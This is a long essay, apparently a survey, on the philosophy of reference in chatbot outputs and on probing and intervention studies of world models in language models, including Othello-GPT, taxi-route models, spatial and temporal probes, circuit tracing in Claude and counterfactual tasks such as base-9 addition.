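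The prediction about grammar has also held up fairly well. Models had good grammar by about 2019, while much of their progress in mathematics came later, with training on problems that have checkable answers. But models also became much larger over those years, so this doesn't show that the two abilities use separate mechanisms.

Mitchell and Krakauer's division of labour looks the weakest. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no record contained those proofs. But mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because it has a huge literature and a computer can check each attempt. A fairer test would use a subject with few written sources and simple causes, such as a newly invented device that nobody has described.

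## Whether a chatbot's words refer to anything

Most of the evidence so far has been about what happens inside a model, but what a word refers to may depend more on where the word came from. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Aristotle was born in Stagira." A historian who wrote this would be making a true statement about a particular man, but if ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the letters wouldn't refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask which of these the chatbot's sentence is more like. Their question is only about the words, not about whether the chatbot itself has Aristotle in mind.

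### Names and their histories

According to an old and natural theory, a name refers to whoever fits what the speaker believes about its bearer. "Aristotle" would then mean something like "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander the Great", and a chatbot without beliefs couldn't use it to name anyone. Koch (2025) notes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model trained on text would also struggle to tell which facts about a person are part of the name's meaning and which merely happen to be true.

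Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that this theory is wrong about people. A student's only belief about Aristotle might be that he wrote the *Republic*, which Plato actually wrote. If the student's beliefs determined whom the name refers to, "Aristotle" would refer to Plato when the student used it, and the student's sentence "Aristotle wrote the *Republic*" would be true. But the student has plainly said something false about Aristotle.

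On Kripke's account, a name begins with a kind of baptism, such as parents naming a baby. Their friends learn the name from them, other people learn it from the friends, and the chain may continue for centuries through books and translations. The student refers to Aristotle because such a chain links the student's use of the name back to him.

Hilary Putnam argued that words for kinds of things work in a similar way. He imagined a planet with a liquid that seems exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have believed the same things about "water", yet their words referred to different liquids, because each community used the word for the liquid around it. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Their word "elm" still refers to elms, because they rely on experts to identify the trees.

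Philosophers call such theories externalist because they hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever stress that, on this view, a symbol's role in a neural network's calculations doesn't determine what the symbol refers to either.

Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to argue against the idea behind the octopus argument, that form alone can't supply reference. They argue that a language model's input is more than form, because people wrote "Aristotle" in those texts as part of a practice that goes back to him. To refer to Aristotle, the model doesn't need to know this history, any more than the student does, but it does need to belong to the community that uses the name. Chatbots take part in conversations in fairly ordinary ways, which Mandelkern and Linzen count as some evidence that chatbots belong, though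 not as proof.

They end with the story of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to send sensible messages, and most people would say that his words refer to things outside. The story makes it plausible that a speaker can refer to things without sensory contact with them. It is less convincing as a comparison with chatbots, because Izzy wants things. One of his messages is "Get me out of here!", and someone who wants to get out can also want to use words as other people do.

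### Must a speaker intend the reference?

Kripke thought that to continue the chain, a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. If chatbots have no intentions, the chain from Aristotle may stop at the training data. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention, like a small child's, would be enough, and they leave open whether a model could have one.

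Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it couldn't. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produced them had suitable intentions, along with beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

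The argument for the first premise starts with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to call her statement false, because she meant the animal. The name "Aristotle" is ambiguous too, because it belongs to both the philosopher, who was born in Stagira, and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wasn't.

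Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. They argue that marks and sounds could mean anything and get their English meanings only by convention, so a speaker has to intend to use one set of conventions. They accept an implicit intention, by which they mean that an inner representation of the right thing leads the speaker to say the word, even if the speaker never thinks about the conventions. But the bat example shows only that an intention can determine which of a word's existing meanings applies, not that the word would have no meaning without one.

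They support the second premise by describing how models work. Tokens often don't match words, so splitting text into tokens loses information about which pieces have a meaning. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and says so, while a model computes which tokens are likely to come next. They also say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

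That last claim is true only of the vector that enters the network, before attention separates the two uses. The premise also depends on what researchers find inside models. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to the bridge under many descriptions and influences what the model writes. This is close to an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it. They could reply that the feature only tracks words that occur together. The main problem would then be how anything inside a model comes to represent the world, rather than a lack of intentions.

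One explanation for the appearance of meaning is that users supply it. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, users take the word to mean the animals, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. In effect, they pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer, though they can still learn from it. An awkward consequence of this view is that if a chatbot wrote that Aristotle was born in Athens, it would not have produced a false statement, only one that is false on the reading users give it.

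Koch accepts for the sake of argument that models have no intentions, but argues that they can do without the one Kripke requires. People use names fairly automatically, and once they have learned a name, it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. Something has to ensure that later uses will continue earlier ones, but only at the point when someone first learns the name. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that a language model's design does it instead, because developers train the model to use words as the training texts use them. Kripke wanted to rule out cases like hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark, and Koch thinks a model built this way can't depart from the established use on its own.

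If a user tells a chatbot about an aardvark called Napoleon, the chatbot will use the name for the aardvark. Koch can treat that as a new chain, which starts with the user and lasts for one conversation. It is harder to show that a model continues the reference of words when it continues a pattern of them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains at all, and argues that their meaning comes from the intentions of the model's designers. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial".

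Jessica Pepp thinks a chatbot's words can refer to things without any substitute for intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, *Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp 2025) argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference, since people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and children use names competently. In a talk called *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes the meaning speakers give to words through their beliefs and intentions from the meaning words already have in the language. Human speech has both, and a chatbot's sentences have only the second. Her position seems the most plausible because it explains how a chatbot's statement can be false without assuming that the chatbot intends anything.

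But the language already contains both uses of "Aristotle", so repetition alone doesn't explain why a chatbot's sentence is about the philosopher rather than Onassis. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a system received about it in training. The idea comes from Gareth Evans, who used it to explain how names can change their reference by accident. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until Europeans mistakenly applied it to the island. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source for that name, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. The objection works if each name has one source, but not if reference depends on the source of the information behind a particular sentence. For "born in Stagira",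 that source is the philosopher.

### Libraries and new names

A book about Aristotle refers to him because its author did, and so does every photocopy of it, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop the view that language models, like books and photocopiers, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. They call this view "bibliotechnism", and it builds on work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik.

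One difficulty is that models write sentences that appear in no book, and copying single words isn't enough to give these sentences a meaning. A program that picked words at random from a library might produce "Aristotle was born in Stagira" by luck, and Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would then have a meaning but the sentence would not. A program that swaps the names in real sentences is different. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the grammar of the original. They think a language model preserves something broader, which they call intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text as English. A model trained on English produces mostly intelligible English, while one trained on gibberish produces gibberish.

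Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as we do but means something entirely different by them. A model trained on either community's texts would have the same weights, so they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns, not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same copies of either community's books, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. Their better point is that a copier keeps the original text, while a model rearranges it.

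Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no text in the library uses it for him. A model might also draw a new picture with typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist before.

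Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people's intentions could explain how a chatbot's words refer to things. The developers' intentions may not, since they might have built the model for another purpose, and the user's may not, since the prompt could have come from a random generator. Readers' interpretations aren't enough either, because readers can find meaning almost anywhere. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before a rainy day, people could learn the next day's weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model itself might have intentions, in the undemanding sense of Dennett's intentional stance.

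Marion Starlight may have a simpler answer, because Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by giving a description. This description uses old words, which could inherit their reference in the usual way. But Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If the model hadn't selected anyone before it wrote the clues, as in Shanahan's game of 20 questions, the name refers to one man rather than the other only because the description fits him.

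### Meaning as a place in a web of concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word's meaning comes from its role in a web of concepts, and doesn't depend mainly on what the word refers to. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, although no such machine exists. In this web, "Aristotle" is connected to Plato, logic and being a man, and so to being mortal. People's writing reflects these connections, so a model can learn them from text.

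The theory works best for logical words. Someone who always infers "A" and "B" from "A and B", and infers "A and B" from "A" and "B" separately, arguably knows everything there is to know about "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern. Its output is high only when both inputs are high, but that doesn't make the output a statement about anything.

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, but not what the things in it are like. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, as long as it has enough members. Suppose the structure is a set S of pairs of numbers from 1 to n. Take any n objects, number them f(1), …, f(n), and define a relation

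R = {(f(i), f(j)) : (i, j) ∈ S}.

R then has exactly the structure S. So if all we know is that some relation has this structure, we know little more than how many things there are.

Suppose all someone knows, from reading, is that north is opposite to south and east is opposite to west, and they have to match the four words with arrows pointing up, down, left and right. If "opposite" could stand for any relation, all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways of matching them would fit. If it has to mean pointing in opposite directions, 8 remain. Learning that "north" goes with the up arrow leaves 2, and learning that "east" goes with the right arrow leaves 1.

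Newman's objection is therefore serious for a theory that relies on structure alone, but a few links to the world can make structure very informative. Ned Block, whose version of conceptual role theory Piantadosi and Hill draw on, also required links to the senses and to action. Without any links to the world, a philosopher on another planet could have the same role in that planet's texts as Aristotle has in ours, and nothing in the relations between words would make "Aristotle" refer to our philosopher rather than theirs.

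### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the vectors in a language model could be about anything outside it. They distinguish five kinds of grounding that people often confuse. The descriptions in the table follow Rhee's summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026).

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
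| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Aristotle" and the man |
| Sensorimotor | Words or concepts and perception or movement | "Lemon" and a sour taste |
| Relational | Words and other words | "Aristotle" and "Plato" |
| Communicative | The understanding of two people in conversation | Both take "Aristotle" to be the philosopher, not Onassis |
| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge | "Stagira" and a database entry on the town |

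Coelho Mollo and Millière think the central problem is referential grounding. A model's internal state is grounded in a thing only if it carries information about that thing through some causal connection, and the model acquired the state *because* it carries that information. The second condition makes mistakes possible. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and sometimes to bees. Unless the response is *for* detecting flies, we can't say the frog is wrong about a bee, because it might be correctly detecting anything that is a fly or a bee. Evolution gives the frog's response its function, and training could do the same for a model's internal state.

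Pretraining on text doesn't seem to give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. Suppose six out of ten texts that mention Aristotle's birthplace wrongly give it as Athens. A model gets the lowest loss by assigning "Athens" a probability of 0.6, so pretraining favours states that track what people write. Post-training that rewards accuracy favours the correct answer, "Stagira", and so favours states that carry information about where Aristotle was born. On this argument, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chatbot to have referential grounding.

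Lederman and Mahowald object that models seem to write meaningful text before any training on human feedback. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that some referential grounding is possible without human feedback, in limited domains. Another worry is that people who rate answers reward what they believe, so training may select for agreement with the raters. Tasks that a computer can check avoid this problem, but few of them cover subjects such as ancient Greece.

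*Meaning and understanding in large language models* also asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would at least mean that a chatbot's statements can be true or false, though the student who thinks Aristotle wrote the *Republic* can make such statements with little understanding. Rhee adds that a link between a word and a thing doesn't explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. To distinguish them, the model needs many learned relations that it can select from according to context.

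### What text teaches about the senses

If reference takes so little knowledge, a model could refer to lemons without knowing anything about their taste. Experiments are needed to find out how much a model can learn about taste, colour or movement from text.

Abdou and colleagues (2021) studied colour words in BERT and other models trained only on text. They compared the models' arrangement of these words with a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements matched more closely than chance would explain, and warm colours matched better than cool ones.

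A year later, Patel and Pavlick tested whether a few examples could connect such a structure to something outside the training text. They showed models a grid made of typed characters, with a position labelled "left", and asked about other grids and related words, such as "right". For colours they used numerical colour codes. Small models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 often gave correct answers for words that the examples hadn't covered. It could still do the task when the researchers rotated all the directions together, but did much worse when they shuffled the labels at random. This fits the compass example, in which a learner who already has the right structure needs only one or two links to complete the matching.

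The most detailed comparison with people is by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They had models from OpenAI and Google rate about 4,400 words that people had rated in two earlier projects, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. The ratings included how pleasant or concrete something is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much they use body parts such as the hands or feet to interact with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales that have little to do with the senses, less close on the sensory scales, and least close on the movement scales. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on the visual scales.

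This is roughly what LeCun's view predicts. Models learn less from text about the physical world than about other things, and images close part of the gap. The evidence that images help is weaker, because the models differed in other ways too, and all of them are now several generations old. Poor ratings are little evidence that a chatbot's words don't refer to anything, since someone born without a sense of smell can still talk about the scent of roses.

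## Whether language models contain a model of the world

A chatbot's words could refer to Paris even if nothing inside it matched the city's layout. But if it contained something like a street plan and used that plan to answer questions, we would have much more reason to say that it understands what it writes about Paris. Researchers can look for such structures because they can record every number a network computes, but it is hard to work out what those numbers represent.

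### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet …" with "are" may have encoded that the subject is plural. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain how researchers can check whether it has.

They start with a probe. They run many sentences through the model, some with singular subjects and some with plural ones, and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers x₁, x₂, and so on. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers:

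score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the layer contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural. But a complicated probe might compute this itself from whatever the layer contains, so researchers prefer simple probes and often try the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

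Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. Researchers test this by changing the model's internal activity, for instance by erasing the information about whether a noun is singular or plural and leaving the rest alone. Models then become worse at making verbs agree, so they do use that information.

Neither test shows that an internal state can be mistaken. Whether it can be depends on what the state is for, as with the frog that responds to a bee. If the state's function is to register whether the subject is singular or plural, researchers can trace a particular error. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe reads "plural", and changing the state to "singular" changes the verb to "is", then the state was mistaken and caused the wrong verb.

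In the minimal sense, a world model is an internal structure that mirrors how things in some domain are related, and that the system relies on to succeed. Millière and Buckner distinguish two more demanding senses. One also requires the structure to be coherent, meaning that its parts fit together as the domain's rules require. The other requires that the system can use the structure to simulate what would happen before choosing what to do.

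### A board game learned from lists of moves

Russell expected a language model to fail at chess in unfamiliar games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, had already tested a similar idea with Othello, a simpler game in which players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

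Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as C4. They didn't tell the network the rules, that there is a board, or that C4 is next to C5. In new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They also trained a version on no games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain its success.

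Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the network's activity. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network, while a more flexible probe was wrong about only 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained them to label discs as black or white, but the network tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was wrong about only 0.4% of squares. This is stronger evidence than the original result, because a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the network's activity and so can compute very little of the board itself.

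The network also uses this board. Li and colleagues edited its activity so that one square seemed to hold a disc of the other colour, which changes the legal moves. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones, compared with about 2.7 and 2.6 without the edits. No game contains the impossible positions, so the network had to be working from the board it represented. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activity.

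Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found very similar representations of the board in all of them. So a network can acquire a world model in the minimal sense just by predicting the next item in a sequence.

### Many rules for one board

An Othello player uses the same rule for trapping discs everywhere on the board. In 2024, researchers examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT and found what looked like a large collection of local rules. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 all belong to that player. This rule works only at one edge, and it is sometimes wrong because it ignores whose discs were on B4 and C4. Later layers usually correct the error. Other neurons respond to patterns that make one particular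 move legal, or to how many moves have been played.

Millière and Buckner take this "bag of heuristics" as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a coherent world model. The network's design may partly explain the heuristics. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, a game can last 60 moves, and the early layers can't use what later layers computed for previous moves. It therefore can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would. It has to reconstruct the board in a few steps from the whole list of moves, and many rough local rules may be a good way to do that.

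The network doesn't always compute the complete board before it finds the legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler clues may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions as expected, so it seems to use the board and the simpler clues together.

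The local rules are mostly about how the network computes the board, so they don't show that the board is absent. But they make the network harder to trust in positions that nobody has checked.

### Good taxi directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that checking the legality of a model's next move is a poor test of whether it has a world model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

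They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same situation. A model with the right picture of the world should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different situations and checks whether the model identifies which continuations are possible in one but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models that had learned to give taxi directions in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example named a start and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random wandering. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, but did badly on both tests.

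Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the directions from the model trained on random routes. The map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so a correct map combined with a few slips would not explain the model's map.

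A model can predict well without a good map if it only needs to know a small part of the city. Shortest routes are very regular and make up a tiny fraction of all possible routes. To continue one, a model can learn which turn usually comes next on the way to a destination, without learning what lies a block to either side. This missing knowledge matters when the model has to take a detour. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

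"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" found inconsistencies in how general-purpose language models handled a puzzle about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further statements after each. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on compression, which measures whether a model treats such sets of clues alike. GPT-4 could therefore solve the finished puzzle without keeping consistent track of the possibilities. It is now an old model, and the result may not hold for reasoning models, which can list the possible seatings before they answer.

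Othello-GPT did better when trained on random games, passing both tests. A version trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as detours were introduced. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games reveal less about the rules, much as shortest routes reveal less about the streets.

### Lost on a good map

The tests of the taxi models measured only their output, so they couldn't show whether bad directions came from a bad map or from the model losing track of its position on a good one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-wandering model and found that its map was good.

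The researchers could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they edited the activity to change the taxi's position to another intersection next to its destination. In a set of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections for the edit. The network's activity also encoded the streets. For 89% of the legal moves they tested, they could use a probe to determine the next intersection from the current activity and the move. The model also represented the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

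The errors came from the way the network stores the map. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. If the signal for the taxi's position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi is. This happened most often when a taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test data.

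Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. That supports the diagnosis, although 0.69 is still well short of 1. The overlap also has some order. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so confusing two of them often does no harm.

But only the model trained on random walks has the good map. The table combines three measures from Vafa and colleagues with the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read with at least 90% accuracy.

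| Routes in the training data | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Readable intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 13% |
| Slightly varied shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 17% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 99.6% |

The original conclusion holds up well for the two models that learned to give efficient directions. They had a general sense of direction but nothing like a complete map of the streets. The random-wandering model comes close to a coherent world model, but its mistakes show that having one doesn't guarantee reliable answers. Even with an excellent map, a model can give wrong directions if it mistakes which street the passenger is on.

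### Orbits without gravity

In a 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and three colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained it on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became good at predicting where a planet would be next. They then gave it a little further training to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

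F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this law should have learned the new task easily. Instead its forces were wrong, and the formula that best fitted them wasn't Newton's. Different samples of solar systems even produced different formulas.

Kepler's ellipses described planetary orbits without a law of gravity, and a network can likewise predict an orbit without calculating the force that bends it. The result is good evidence that the network hadn't organised what it learned around Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network had no model of an orbit. The further training may also have failed to use something the network had already learned, which the taxi model's hidden map makes more plausible. Still, accurate predictions alone wouldn't reveal whether a network had found a law, which would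 disappoint someone who hoped to discover new physics by training one on data.

### Maps of places and dates in language models

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned from one kind of sequence. Chatbots learn from text about nearly everything, so they have far more to represent, and their training does less to reward representing any one city in detail.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in the Llama 2 models. They gave the models the names of about 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probes for the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places they hadn't seen. Gurnee and Tegmark ran similar tests for places in the United States (86%) and New York City (36%). They also tested dates, including the deaths of historical figures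 (84%), the release of songs, films and books (89%) and the publication of news headlines (75%). The probes were more accurate for larger models.

A probe can make a model's map look better than it is. If a model stored only which country each place is in, a probe trained on real coordinates could still learn where the countries are and put every French town near the middle of France. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probes. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving out the place's country raised this error from 7% to 16% for the largest model, while random guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call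 this weak evidence that the model has its own map, and it doesn't rule out that the model stores a hierarchy of regions instead.

Such maps can come from simple patterns in text. Earlier researchers had recovered rough positions for a few hundred well-known cities from how often their names occur together. This supports Sutskever's claim that text is a projection of the world, but it also means that being able to read a map from a model does not prove that the model's processing is sophisticated.

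The evidence that models *use* these representations is stronger for time than for space. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in a smaller Llama 2 model whose activity varied with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed the neuron's activity at different values, the model changed the decade it gave for a famous work. A comparable test for the map would be to change a city's position in the model's activity and check whether the model's answers about distances and directions changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps as ingredients of a world model but say the maps alone don't amount to a "dynamic causal world model".

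### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's commercial chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku combines facts. They trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They could then trace which features affected which others, and test the resulting explanation by changing the activity inside Claude itself.

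Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain.

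Claude also uses its method of adding 36 and 59, which combines a rough estimate with the last digit, when it hasn't been given a sum. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when Claude was about to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. So Claude didn't just recall the year for that volume, even though the feature works like an entry in an addition table.

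Claude's explanation that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1 was wrong. That is how people describe addition, and Claude had learned to explain sums from human text. It had learned to do them by a separate process.

These are examples of internal structure that a model uses, but each covers a very small part of the world. Lindsey and colleagues chose cases where their method worked, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These cases don't show that Claude's knowledge of geography or arithmetic forms a coherent whole.

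Mistakes about ordinary stories can show that a model lacks some ability but, as with the taxi model, be misleading about which one. In one psychological test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Early chatbots often still answered "chocolate" when the story made the bag transparent. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Pi and colleagues (2025) that traced many such errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. Models often corrected them when the story stated that people can see through a transparent bag.

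A model may also form a good representation and then fail to use it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues in which language models learned new representations from the text they were given but sometimes didn't use them when a task required it.

### Trying things out in advance

The most demanding kind of world model is one that a system can use to simulate what happens next and plan ahead. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves rather than good ones, and Millière and Buckner see no evidence that it simulates future moves to find a way to win. The taxi model's compass and map are likewise enough to choose each turn as it comes, without planning ahead.

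The best evidence of planning in these experiments comes from poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found such plans in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

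Choosing a rhyme in advance is planning, because it requires holding a goal and choosing words that lead to it. But it doesn't necessarily require predicting how a situation will change, such as what would happen if someone pushed a bottle near its top.

Reasoning models can also simulate a situation by writing it down, working out what a move would change and continuing from the result. Each written step becomes input for the next, which avoids the limit that stops Othello-GPT from replaying a game. It is hard to tell how much the models' answers depend on these steps. Millière and Buckner report that models can reach correct answers after invalid steps, and that training on nonsensical steps has sometimes improved performance. An experimenter could test this dependence by changing the written position of one chess piece partway through the working and checking whether the model's later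 moves fit the altered board.

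## Whether right answers come from general rules or from memory

Probes and interventions need access to a network's internal activity, but anyone with a chatbot can run a simpler test. The tester changes a familiar problem so that the rule for solving it still applies but the remembered answer is wrong. A system that uses the rule should do about as well as before, while one that relies on memory should tend to give the old answer.

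### Adding in base 9

In ordinary base-10 addition, we carry 1 when a column reaches ten, but in base 9, which has no digit 9, we carry when it reaches nine. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we do the same again and get 100. The method is almost the same as in base 10, but having memorised base-10 sums doesn't help.

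*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered 11 tasks in this way and tested GPT-4 and three other models on both versions. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Predicting what a program does | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
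| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Giving the coordinates of three objects | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98% | 9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 88% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left there.

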